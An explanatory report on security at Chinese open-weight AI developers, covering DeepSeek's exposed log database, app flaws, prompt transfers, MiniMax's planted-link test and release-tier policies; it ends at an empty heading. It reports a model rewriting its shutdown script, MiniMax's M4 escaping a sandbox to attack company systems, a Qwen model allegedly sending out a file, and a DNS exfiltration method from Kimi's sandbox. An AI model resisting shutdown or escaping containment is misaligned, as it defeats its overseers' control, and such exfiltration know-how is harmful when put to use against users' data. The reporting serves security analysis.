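# Information security at DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of open-weight AI models

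## What do developers that publish their weights still need to protect?

DeepSeek, an artificial-intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, trains large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It lets anyone download the weights of most of its models for free. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model whose weights are published is called an open-weight model. Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax publish weights too. All five companies still keep private their unreleased models, the data and code behind the released ones, the passwords to their own machines, and records of what their users typed. Information security means stopping people from reading, altering or destroying such things without permission.

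### The developers and what they publish

Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer paid for the early models but is no longer the only backer. According to *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, DeepSeek has raised 105.5 billion yuan so far, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL leading the second funding round.

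DeepSeek offers its models through two channels. People can use its hosted service through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. They can also download the models, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company now assesses the two channels separately, so it may offer a model as a service without ever releasing the weights. DeepSeek still makes open releases, and its V4.1 Flash 1017 headed Brand and Lambert's October 2026 round-up of open models, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*.

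Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models, has changed course on releasing the weights of its largest ones. In August 2026 it put the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a first for the Max line, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Alibaba promised smaller open versions, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). One of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use (第一财经, *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*, 2026). Chinese media had described an argument inside Alibaba that January, in which the technical team wanted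 to release weights in full and management cared more about API revenue, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

The start-up Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its full weights on 27 July. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM series. It kept its flagship closed in 2024, but one of its product directors told an interviewer that its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published the reasoning model R1. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that users vote on, in which Zhipu's GLM-4.6 shared first place among open models by December 2025. MiniMax, another start-up, published the weights of its M1 and M2 models in 2025, but this doesn't show whether the weights of M4, the flagship whose launch TechNode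 reported on 4 December 2026, are also open.

### Why nobody can take back a published file

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would fill about 2.4 terabytes, which is slow to send over a network but fits on a single hard drive.

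Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also train it further, for instance so that it refuses fewer dangerous requests. The developer can delete its own upload, but not the copies other people have downloaded or the models they have built from them. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 such derivatives on Hugging Face. Cheung and Wang observe that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the files went once people have modified them and passed them along.

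The download also lacks some of the hosted service's safety measures. On its own servers, a developer can filter requests and answers with separate software called guardrails. The financial journalist 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an account of DeepSeek's new release policy, that these guardrails are not included with the weights.

### What stays inside the company

DeepSeek says in its account of its models that it is "adhering to an open-source approach", though many people would object to the term. Meinhardt and colleagues note the argument that a model is truly open-source only if its training data and training code are also published, which they say is uncommon. Even a developer that publishes every finished model therefore has many unreleased assets, and their value depends on who steals them.

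A model awaiting release quickly loses its value as a secret. Someone who copied Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 would have had it ten days before everyone else. A rival might pay for that early access to study the design or prepare a response.

Models that a developer never means to publish are much more valuable to steal. A thief with the weights of Qwen4-Max would avoid both the cost of training it and Alibaba's price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). Alibaba could not monitor what the thief did or cut off access. Rivals can get some of the same benefit by distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers, but this takes a great many queries and produces an imitation rather than the original model.

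Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. A stolen intermediate checkpoint can be more dangerous than the finished model if it dates from before the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, because the thief has no refusals to remove. A series of checkpoints would also give a competitor a good idea of how the training went, including the parts that failed.

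Developers that publish their weights still need to protect their training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large models, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers "through legally signed agreements". A thief would get that material without paying for it, already cleaned and selected by DeepSeek. A leak would also let outsiders check what a company trained on, which matters where copyright or distillation is in dispute. Data that a developer leaves out can be sensitive too. Alibaba said it removed data aimed at boosting attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training set, and an attacker would want that data if Alibaba kept it.

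A developer's code includes the programs that train a model and those that serve it to users, and DeepSeek has released its serving code only in part. On 2 December 2026 it published the software that runs its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. 崔 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, written for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the median wait for the first token in live use was 277 milliseconds, on inputs averaging 98,400 tokens. Much of that speed comes from a distributed cache, which stores earlier calculations so that the machines need not repeat them, and which covered 97.2% of the input. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, told the newspaper that the components DeepSeek has not fully published include this cache and the software that balances load between copies of the model. Stealing those components would lower a competitor's running costs, but stealing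 the training code would show it how to build the next model, which may be worth more than the last one.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that people and programs use to log in. They are valuable mainly because they give access to everything else on this list. The DeepSeek database that security researchers found open to the internet in January 2025 contained some credentials. With the right token, a thief could also upload a file to Hugging Face under the developer's name.

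Unlike the theft of a developer's other secrets, the theft of user records mainly harms people outside the company. People paste contracts, source code and personal problems into chatbots. A criminal could use these records for fraud or blackmail, and an intelligence service could use them to learn what a foreign company or ministry is working on. The records accumulate in the developer's hosted service, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves none with the developer.

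### Why safety depends on keeping a model in

DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk, published on 3 December 2026, makes the security of unreleased weights a safety question. The company will compare each new model with others in four areas, which are cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer or shut down a system. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the three resulting tiers. An L1 model is weaker in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model available, and DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary safety checks. An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier, and it needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people. For an L3 model,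 which matches or exceeds the frontier, the company must also document a sufficient safety margin below its red lines, the levels of risk it treats as unacceptable, and it will not publish the model if the risk is too high.

That last commitment holds only as long as nobody steals the weights. A thief is not bound by the conditions and may pass the weights on to people the committee never considered. Because DeepSeek approves the hosted service separately, a model it has refused to publish may still be running on its production servers. Such a model is harder to guard than one in storage, because more machines hold it and more staff need access to those machines.

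*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured how the model behaves with and without guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned it from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that designed and ran the tests itself and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. The model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Attackers who adapted their prompts to get round its refusals cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points. The shutdown figures need some caution, because the testers often saw signs that the model recognised this kind of test as a test. The attack results are more useful here, and they suggest that a thief would face much weaker defences than a customer does.

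A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's national security, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. By the same reasoning, theft would be a minor worry today. Concordia AI's tests give this some support, since they found V4 Pro 0813 less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. But the argument concerns large-scale use, and a criminal group trying to break into one company's network does not need to serve millions of users. The argument also weakens as the developers' models become more capable. By DeepSeek's own definition, an L3 model would be at least as capable, in the area that worries the company most, as anything a thief could get elsewhere.

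Because the tiers measure a model against what other developers have already published, a model can move down a tier without changing. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model may drop from L2 to L1 within a day, and DeepSeek may then publish the weights it was guarding. Until then, staff have to treat any copy as highly sensitive, perhaps without anyone knowing the release date in advance. The government may also come to influence that date. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring approval before developers share frontier models abroad, though Brand and Lambert point out that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology.

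### Three ways for security to fail

Security specialists divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when someone reads or copies information without permission, as when a contractor takes the weights of Qwen4-Max home on a drive. Integrity fails when someone changes data or systems without permission. For example, an intruder could add poisoned examples to the training data so that the finished model writes flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears. Availability fails when a developer can't use something it needs, as when an attacker encrypts the only checkpoints of a half-finished training run and demands a ransom.

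Publishing a model's weights ends their confidentiality but greatly improves their availability, because thousands of copies survive any attack on the developer. Cheung and Wang give this as one reason Beijing favours open weights, since a ministry or bank that holds the file can run it offline and no supplier can cut off its access. Integrity becomes more important. If someone tampers with a model before release, everyone who downloads it gets the tampered version, and the developer cannot recall those copies to repair them.

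### What the evidence can establish

None of the five companies lets outsiders inspect its defences and publish what they find, so nearly everything known about those defences is indirect. The available kinds of evidence about what the companies do rank roughly as follows.

1. Outside scans and tests come first, because someone observed something and others can often check it. A scan that finds an open database proves that the database was open on that day. A scan that finds nothing proves very little, since outsiders see only the systems that face the internet. Tests of a model through its API, like Concordia AI's, are good evidence of how the model behaves and no evidence of how the company stores it.
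2. Company statements are strong on releases, which anyone can confirm by downloading the file, and on admissions of failure, which a company has no reason to invent. They are weaker as assurances. Alibaba announced that Qwen4-Max beat leading rivals on coding, while its own charts, as Stan relates, had it at 48.5 on one coding test against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. On promises such as DeepSeek's, 刘 comments that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep them when safety and commercial interest conflict.
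3. Anonymous reporting is often the only source on life inside a company, and most of what is known about travel limits on DeepSeek's staff comes from it. Several people who tell a newspaper the same thing can establish that a practice probably exists. They can rarely establish its written terms, how many people it covers, or the reason for it.
4. Rivals' allegations come from people with technical skill and a motive. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment. If a rival publishes its logs, the claim deserves the weight of an outside test. Without them it is a reason to go and look.
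5. Legal texts are the firmest evidence of what a company must do. They come last because no statute contains an observation of a company doing it.

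## What did the exposed DeepSeek database of January 2025 show?

In January 2025 DeepSeek left a database of its service logs open to anyone on the internet. Wiz, a New York cloud security company, found the database and published an account on 29 January, the same week that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. Wiz gave the addresses, the method and a description of the contents, so the basic facts are fairly solid. The implications for the security of DeepSeek's models are much less clear, because Wiz reported finding chat records and keys in the database, but no weights.

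### How Wiz got in

Gal Nagli, the researcher who wrote the report, began examining DeepSeek's systems from outside by listing its subdomains, the named addresses under deepseek.com. A researcher can collect these from public records, or try likely names and note which ones respond. Nagli found about 30 that were reachable from the internet. Most hosted things DeepSeek meant to be public, such as the chatbot, a status page and API documentation.

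He then looked for open ports, the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but on two hosts, oauth2callback.deepseek.com and dev.deepseek.com, Nagli found that 8123 and 9000 were open too. They led to a ClickHouse database that required no password, which he reached within minutes of starting his search.

ClickHouse is open-source database software originally developed at the Russian company Yandex. It stores data column by column, rather than row by row as many databases do, so a search of one column can skip the others. This suits logs, the records that programs keep of their activity, because engineers mostly search them for patterns, such as which requests failed in the past hour. ClickHouse also comes with a simple web page where users can run queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and read the results. Nagli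 opened that page and typed "SHOW TABLES", which returned a list of the database's tables.

Logins let a database give each account different permissions. Without them, everyone who connects is treated as the same default user, and according to Wiz, that user had full control of DeepSeek's database. Full control allows a stranger to copy, change or delete records, so this one failure put confidentiality, integrity and availability at risk. Tampering with logs also makes an intrusion harder to investigate, because engineers rely on them to work out what the intruder did.

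*Securing Cloud Databases*, a follow-up article by the security firm Wiz and ClickHouse's engineers, lists three configuration errors. DeepSeek's server accepted connections from any internet address, it didn't encrypt the traffic, and its default user had no password. Either a password or a restriction on addresses would have kept Nagli out, but encryption would not have, because it protects traffic from eavesdroppers and doesn't control who can connect.

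### What the logs held

One table, named log_stream, held more than a million entries, the oldest dated 6 January 2025. The entries were unencrypted, so anyone who opened the table could read them. Nagli said they included chat histories, API keys, directory structures and details of the backend, the systems that run the chatbot out of users' sight. They also named internal endpoints, the addresses DeepSeek's programs use to communicate with each other. The prompts Wiz looked at were in Chinese, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, though Wiz thought there might be some in other languages.

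The endpoints and directory structures would have helped an attacker plan a break-in, but they don't give access to anything by themselves.

How much the keys mattered depends on whose they were. Silicon UK describes them as users' authentication tokens, while Wiz referred more loosely to "API Secrets" and "secret keys". A thief with a customer's key could run queries at the customer's expense. A key that one DeepSeek program uses to log in to another would be far more serious, since it might give access to a second system holding something more valuable than logs. Wiz did not say whether it saw any keys of that kind.

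A million entries is also a small number for a service as busy as DeepSeek. It averages about 43,000 a day over the 23 days between 6 January and Wiz's report. South Korea's data-protection regulator later estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 daily users in that country alone between mid-January and mid-February, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), and a single chat message usually produces several log entries. So either the true total was far above a million, which Wiz's "over 1 million" allows, or this database received only part of DeepSeek's traffic. It may have been a test system that engineers had connected to the live service, since "dev" in the host name is a common abbreviation for development, but this is only a guess. It would not excuse much, because people's real conversations don't belong in an open test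 system either.

### The warning and the repair

Wiz did not know whom to contact at DeepSeek, which reportedly had no public relations staff, so Wiz sent details of the problem to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but Silicon UK reports that the exposure ended within half an hour. In Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says*, Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, says it ended in "less than an hour".

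The quick repair counts in DeepSeek's favour. Somebody read a stranger's message during what was probably the busiest week in the company's history, took it seriously and had the authority to act on it. But the half hour is measured from the warning, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long the database had been open before that. The oldest log entry dates from 6 January, but the exposure could have begun earlier if DeepSeek deleted old logs on a schedule, or much later if an engineer opened the ports only after the logs had built up.

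DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not given a root cause when InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks* covered the case. No later public explanation from the company is known, and any report it owed to Chinese regulators would not have to be public, so outsiders have had to guess at the cause.

ClickHouse's chief executive pointed out that the software refuses outside connections by default, which puts the blame on whoever changed the settings. Altinity, a separate company that runs ClickHouse for customers, criticized the default security as "pretty relaxed" because the default user could work without a password. It also blamed deployments that use Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs so that an engineer can start it with one short command.

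The two accounts can both be right, but the difference between them affects how careless DeepSeek looks. Exposing an ordinary ClickHouse installation without a password takes two deliberate steps. The administrator has to decline to set a password when prompted and confirm that choice, then edit the network settings despite an explicit warning. In the Docker version of the time, the default user could have no password from the start, so an engineer only had to publish the ports. ClickHouse's engineers treated this as a weakness in their own product. They disabled network access for the default user in their official Docker packages and applied the change to five earlier releases. Altinity writes as if DeepSeek used Docker, but doesn't say how it knows.

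InfoQ also reports a suggestion from a user of X that attackers had changed the database's configuration. DeepSeek was under attack that week. It paused new sign-ups and blamed a "large-scale malicious attack", according to Nolan (2025), *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*. This was suggested to be a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic until it stops working. That would not change a database's settings, so an intruder would have needed another way in. It seems at least as likely that an engineer hurriedly opened a port to find out why the service was failing, but no one has produced evidence for either explanation.

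### What Wiz saw and what it thought possible

Nagli saw the list of tables and enough of the log table to describe its columns and contents. Wiz says that, for ethical reasons, it ran no intrusive queries beyond this kind of listing. Its more alarming statements are therefore about things it did not try.

ClickHouse has a function that reads a file from the machine it runs on and returns the contents as a table. Wiz said that an attacker might use it to take plaintext passwords and proprietary information straight from the server, "depending on their ClickHouse configuration". The configuration matters because ClickHouse normally limits this function to a single folder set aside for the purpose. Wiz did not establish whether DeepSeek had kept that limit or whether the machine held anything worth stealing.

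Wiz also warned of "potential privilege escalation within the DeepSeek environment". Privilege escalation means using limited access to gain more, for example by finding an administrator's password in a log and using it on another system. The many keys in the logs make this plausible, and many serious intrusions proceed this way. But Wiz did not report logging in to any second system, so its findings don't show how far an intruder would have got.

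Luttwak told Reuters that "we believe we're not the only ones who found it", because it had been so easy to find. This is reasonable, since criminals and researchers both scan the internet for well-known ports, including 8123 and 9000, the usual ones for ClickHouse. However, Wiz published no evidence of another visitor. DeepSeek may know more, because ClickHouse can record each query and the IP address it came from, although an intruder with full control of the database could have erased those records.

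There is no public evidence that model weights were reachable. Wiz's report does not mention weights, checkpoints, training data or training code. DeepSeek had already published the weights of V3 and R1, and the report contains no direct information about any models DeepSeek was training for later release.

Wiz had a commercial interest in the finding. DeepSeek was the most talked-about company of the week, so finding a hole in its security was excellent publicity, and the follow-up article includes instructions for using Wiz's product to find exposed ClickHouse databases. This interest probably affected the choice of target and the emphasis on what an attacker might have done, but it gives less reason to doubt the finding itself. Wiz named the hosts and ports, and DeepSeek could easily have denied a false claim about them. ClickHouse's engineers had good reason to dispute a story that embarrassed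 their product, but they accepted it and changed their software. However, they don't say that they examined DeepSeek's server themselves, so their article is not a second, independent inspection.

### From a log database to a training cluster

An intruder would have needed several more security failures to get from the open database to an unreleased model on the training cluster, the large group of linked machines on which a developer trains its models.

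1. The database would have had to yield a working password or key, or control of the machine it ran on.
2. That key or machine would have had to reach the internal network where DeepSeek stores its checkpoints.
3. The storage system would have had to accept the intruder as someone entitled to read them.
4. The intruder would have had to copy the files out before anyone stopped the transfer. A model the size of R1 takes up roughly 700 gigabytes.

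Wiz showed that the starting point existed. It provided no evidence about the later steps, except that the exposed keys make the first of them easier to imagine.

DeepSeek has published a little about its internal systems, which helps somewhat with the second step. According to DeepSeek's *open-infra-index*, a public guide to its infrastructure code, the company saves and reloads checkpoints through 3FS, a file system it built to store files across many machines. 3FS and ClickHouse are different software, so control of the log database would not in itself have given control of the checkpoints.

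Serving customers and training models may be less separate than that suggests. According to DeepSeek's description of its service, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company uses all its machines to answer users during the busy daytime hours and moves some of them to research and training at night, when demand falls. The same file system also handles both jobs, loading training data and checkpoints and holding cached calculations for the live service. Training on isolated machines would give an intruder in the live service fewer routes to the company's unfinished models.

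Sharing hardware does not prove that an intruder could cross from one use to the other, though. A developer can separate the two with different accounts and network rules, and can wipe machines before reassigning them. The log database may also have been separate from this hardware. Programs send their logs to a collecting server, which can receive them without being able to connect back. DeepSeek could have sent its logs to a cheap rented cloud server and forgotten about it, or the server could have been inside the main network with broad access. The published facts fit both arrangements, so they do not show whether an intruder could have reached the model weights through the database.

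### Weak controls or one bad week?

The exposure can be read as evidence of weak basic controls, because any one of several ordinary precautions would have prevented it. These include a password, a firewall to block outside connections, or a setting that made the database accept connections only from internal machines. If those failed, a routine scan of DeepSeek's own addresses should have found the problem, since Nagli needed only minutes and standard methods. A mature company expects individual engineers to make mistakes and arranges its defences so that a single mistake doesn't expose its data. William Wright, who runs the consultancy Closed Door Security, called it "a rookie mistake" in Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error*.

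The contents of the logs strengthen this case, and the rush of new users doesn't explain them well. DeepSeek had set up its logging to record conversations and keys in readable form. ClickHouse can mask sensitive text before writing it to its own logs, and engineers commonly strip keys from logs because logs often end up in places with weaker protection. The readable keys therefore suggest a lax practice that would have existed even if the database had never been exposed to the internet.

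DeepSeek does not seem to have lacked technical skill either. It reports that its 3FS storage system can read 6.6 tebibytes of data a second across 180 machines, which takes very good engineers to build. The company seems instead to have put that talent into speed and cost and given security less attention, though skill at building fast storage is weak evidence of how many people it employed in security.

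In DeepSeek's defence, it was a young company whose product had suddenly become one of the most popular in the world. Its engineers had to keep the service running for a flood of new users while under attack. People in that position quickly set up temporary tools, such as a log database for diagnosing faults. If the database ran in Docker, a single careless setting might have been enough to expose it. Christakis and Raj (2026) suggest in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the company's uneven dealings with foreign regulators might reflect "rational prioritization by a resource-constrained startup". They were writing about compliance with privacy law, not this database, but the same shortage of people could explain both.

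The mistake is also common. ClickHouse's engineers counted more than 30,000 ClickHouse servers reachable from the internet in early 2025. Many of those presumably had passwords, so fewer databases were open, but the figure shows how often companies leave this software reachable by outsiders. Western companies, including Microsoft, have exposed data in similar ways. Wiz picked DeepSeek because it was famous, and without similar scans of Moonshot, Zhipu and the other developers in the same month, the finding cannot show that DeepSeek was worse than they were.

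The oldest entries date from three weeks before the app reached the top of the App Store, so DeepSeek was probably collecting these logs, including the keys in them, before the worst of the rush. That makes it harder to blame the exposure on the rush, though the ports may have opened only later. Even if the whole mistake happened in one busy afternoon, it would still show that DeepSeek had no check that worked when its staff were busy, which is when an attacker would choose to act.

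Both explanations could therefore be true, since an overworked engineer could have made the error and weak controls could have let it stand. The finding is strong evidence that user records and credentials were poorly protected at that time, but only weak evidence about the protection of unreleased weights. A company that neglects passwords on one system is somewhat more likely to neglect them on others, but many organisations guard their most valuable assets far better than their logs. A small group of researchers who know what a checkpoint is worth might secure it carefully while a different team leaves the logging server open.

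Few details are known about what DeepSeek changed afterwards. South Korea's regulator announced the results of its preliminary investigation in April 2025. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the company had by then fixed several security vulnerabilities that the foreign press had criticised. The article does not name the exposed database among them, but it may well have been one, since it was the most widely reported of DeepSeek's security problems. The regulator still advised DeepSeek to strengthen security across the systems that process personal data. Its investigation concerned the privacy of Korean users, and the published findings do not cover how DeepSeek stores its models.

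## What do other incidents and outside tests show about these companies?

Researchers, a regulator and the companies themselves have described security problems at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in addition to the open database that Wiz found. Most of these problems exposed user records, and none is a confirmed theft of unreleased weights. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, are a separate matter because they reveal flaws in the model's behaviour and give no access to the company's files.

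### The attacks of January 2025

DeepSeek's service began to falter on the morning of Monday 27 January 2025, two days before Wiz published its report. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reports that DeepSeek blamed attacks but did not respond to questions about their source, and that it limited sign-ups while existing users could still log in. The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* quotes a notice that allowed only people with Chinese phone numbers to open accounts. DeepSeek had reopened sign-ups by the following week, according to Jitterbit's *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns*.

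DeepSeek gave no technical details at the time, so outsiders guessed at the cause. TechRadar's *DeepSeek forced to pause new signups following large scale cyberattack* suggested a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic, because the trouble affected both the API and the web chat. *Chinese state media blames US for cyberattack that disrupted DeepSeek* (Sankaran, 2025) reported a claim that the attacks came from the United States, and also reported that the attackers tried to crack users' credentials. Cracked credentials would have exposed users' chat histories, while a denial-of-service attack alone would only have disrupted the service.

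The phone-number rule doesn't fit either description of the attack very well. An attacker doesn't need an account to flood a website, and someone guessing existing users' passwords could have continued despite it. The rule would have made it harder to create fake accounts in bulk. It would also have cut demand from genuine new users abroad, which an overloaded company might have wanted anyway. The disruption is well documented, but no one has published evidence that the attackers reached DeepSeek's internal systems.

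### Faults in DeepSeek's iPhone app

In early February NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security testing for mobile apps, published an examination of DeepSeek's iPhone app. Its researchers ran the app on real phones, recorded its network traffic and inspected its code.

They found that the app sent some registration and device data without encryption, including the phone's language and operating system. Apple's system normally blocks unencrypted connections, but DeepSeek had switched that protection off for the whole app. Krebs on Security (2025) explained that anyone with access to a network carrying the traffic could read and change the data.

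Where the app did encrypt data, it sometimes did so badly. One function used Triple DES, an outdated method, with a key written into the app. Every copy of such an app contains the same key, so an attacker who extracts it from one phone can decrypt the data from any other. The function also left out the initialisation vector, a value that should vary so that the same text doesn't always produce the same encrypted result. However, NowSecure traced the data this function was protecting and found that it was a user ID the app had generated.

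The researchers also recovered a username and password from a cache on the phone, where Apple's networking software stores server responses unless a developer turns this off. A thief would typically need physical access to the unlocked phone to read the cache.

NowSecure's summary is more alarming than its evidence. The company warns that businesses could lose "prompt data" and strategic plans, but its own list of the app's connections shows that chat and login requests went to encrypted addresses. NowSecure, which urged organisations to remove the app, also sells the kind of testing it recommended. Still, the flaws it reported are specific enough for another researcher to check, and it withheld the key until DeepSeek could fix the problem. That fix may have been among the repairs the South Korean regulator noted in April.

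A phone app holds no model weights, so these faults affect only users' data. As with the open database, a safe setting was available, and someone at DeepSeek either turned it off or never turned it on.

### User prompts at Volcano Engine

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. New downloads stopped a month later, after DeepSeek acknowledged neglecting some of the country's data-protection rules, according to GDN Online. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, then found that DeepSeek had been sending users' information to three companies in China and one in the United States. DeepSeek had not asked for consent or mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy.

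One recipient, the ByteDance-affiliated cloud provider Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, also got the text of users' prompts. NowSecure had independently seen the iPhone app send device and performance data to the same provider, which is also known as Volcengine.

DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers. It said it used Volcano's cloud to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, and that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the commission replied that neither purpose required whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. DeepSeek also had no way for users to keep their prompts out of model training until it added one on 17 March.

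The evidence of the transfers is strong because DeepSeek gave documents about them to the commission. The estimate of 1.5 million affected users, which Radio Free Asia repeats, is less reliable. It appears to multiply 50,000 daily users by 30 days, which would count anyone who used the app every day as 30 people.

DeepSeek sent the data deliberately, so this was not a break-in. The transfer still weakened security because a second company's staff and systems now had to protect the prompts, and users had no way of knowing that when deciding what to paste into the chatbot. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have Volcano delete the prompts. Its recommendations would become binding only if DeepSeek accepted them, and the company would then have 60 days to report on its progress.

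DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April, but accepted the recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Christakis and Raj describe the result as cooperative compliance reached within ten weeks, and contrast it with other regulators' cases. Chinese officials have since begun investigating an allegation that DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed user prompts to Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

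In April 2025, a US congressional committee claimed that DeepSeek sends American users' data directly to the Chinese Communist Party. The evidence Radio Free Asia cites is a connection between DeepSeek's backend and the carrier China Mobile. That connection could carry the data, but it doesn't establish that the Party received any.

### Planted links at MiniMax

The most serious recent finding concerns MiniMax. Between July and November 2026, the American security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million test requests containing private web links and dummy login details. Nobody else should have known the links, so any visit meant that a person or program had seen the request. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, states that links sent through MiniMax's cloud were visited repeatedly two to three days later.

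One link appeared weeks later in a channel on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat service, and people opened it from devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region but could not confirm that anyone there had opened the links. After the automated visits stopped on 22 October, someone tried to download private code collections that Dragos had mentioned in its prompts.

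MiniMax said its security system had automatically opened links in requests from third-party services to check them for threats. It said it had deleted the links, ended the practice, and found no evidence that whole conversations had leaked. It did not comment on the Feishu channel or the attempts to download code.

This explanation could account for the first visits, although a scanner meant to stop threats would normally check a link at once, not days later. It doesn't account for the rest, because someone must have kept a link and pasted it into a chat for it to appear there weeks later. Other companies use Feishu too, so the link's appearance there doesn't implicate ByteDance. The person who pasted it could have worked for MiniMax or a contractor, or been an intruder who had copied the data. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського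 AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), another summary of the Reuters report, also describes the people who gained access as unknown.

The requests included an instruction not to store the data, so the test is also good evidence that MiniMax didn't keep its promises on retention. Many customers probably didn't know about the risk because they reached MiniMax through resellers. One reseller, Atlas Cloud, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three models to treat any secrets they had submitted as compromised. Another, OpenRouter, removed three providers and notified the affected users.

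### Sandboxes at Moonshot and MiniMax

Developers often run model-written code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the code. Moonshot's Kimi assistant has one. In *Kimi Sandbox*, the independent researcher elvec1o reported getting data out of it through DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses. The researcher encoded the data as text, put it into the names of made-up addresses and had the sandbox look them up. The lookups went to a server the researcher controlled, which recorded the names.

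In this way, 34 lookups carried 1,238 bytes, or about 36 bytes each. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take more than 27 billion lookups, but one is enough for a password. The more likely victim is a user who asks Kimi to process a malicious document, if the document can trick Kimi into running such code on the user's files. The researcher took only the sandbox's own settings and did not report reaching other customers' data or Moonshot's internal network. Moonshot's response is unknown, and the evidence comes from one self-published test.

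MiniMax has said that during tests and training, its M4 model combined several software flaws to escape a sandbox, gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack the company's infrastructure, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. MiniMax said the finding led it to strengthen its internal defences.

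This admission of failure also makes the company's product look capable. MiniMax's account, as Ma relates it, leaves out which systems the model attacked and whether it could have read any weights. If the account is accurate, MiniMax learned from its own model's attack that its defences had holes a capable attacker could also have used.

### The ByteDance intern

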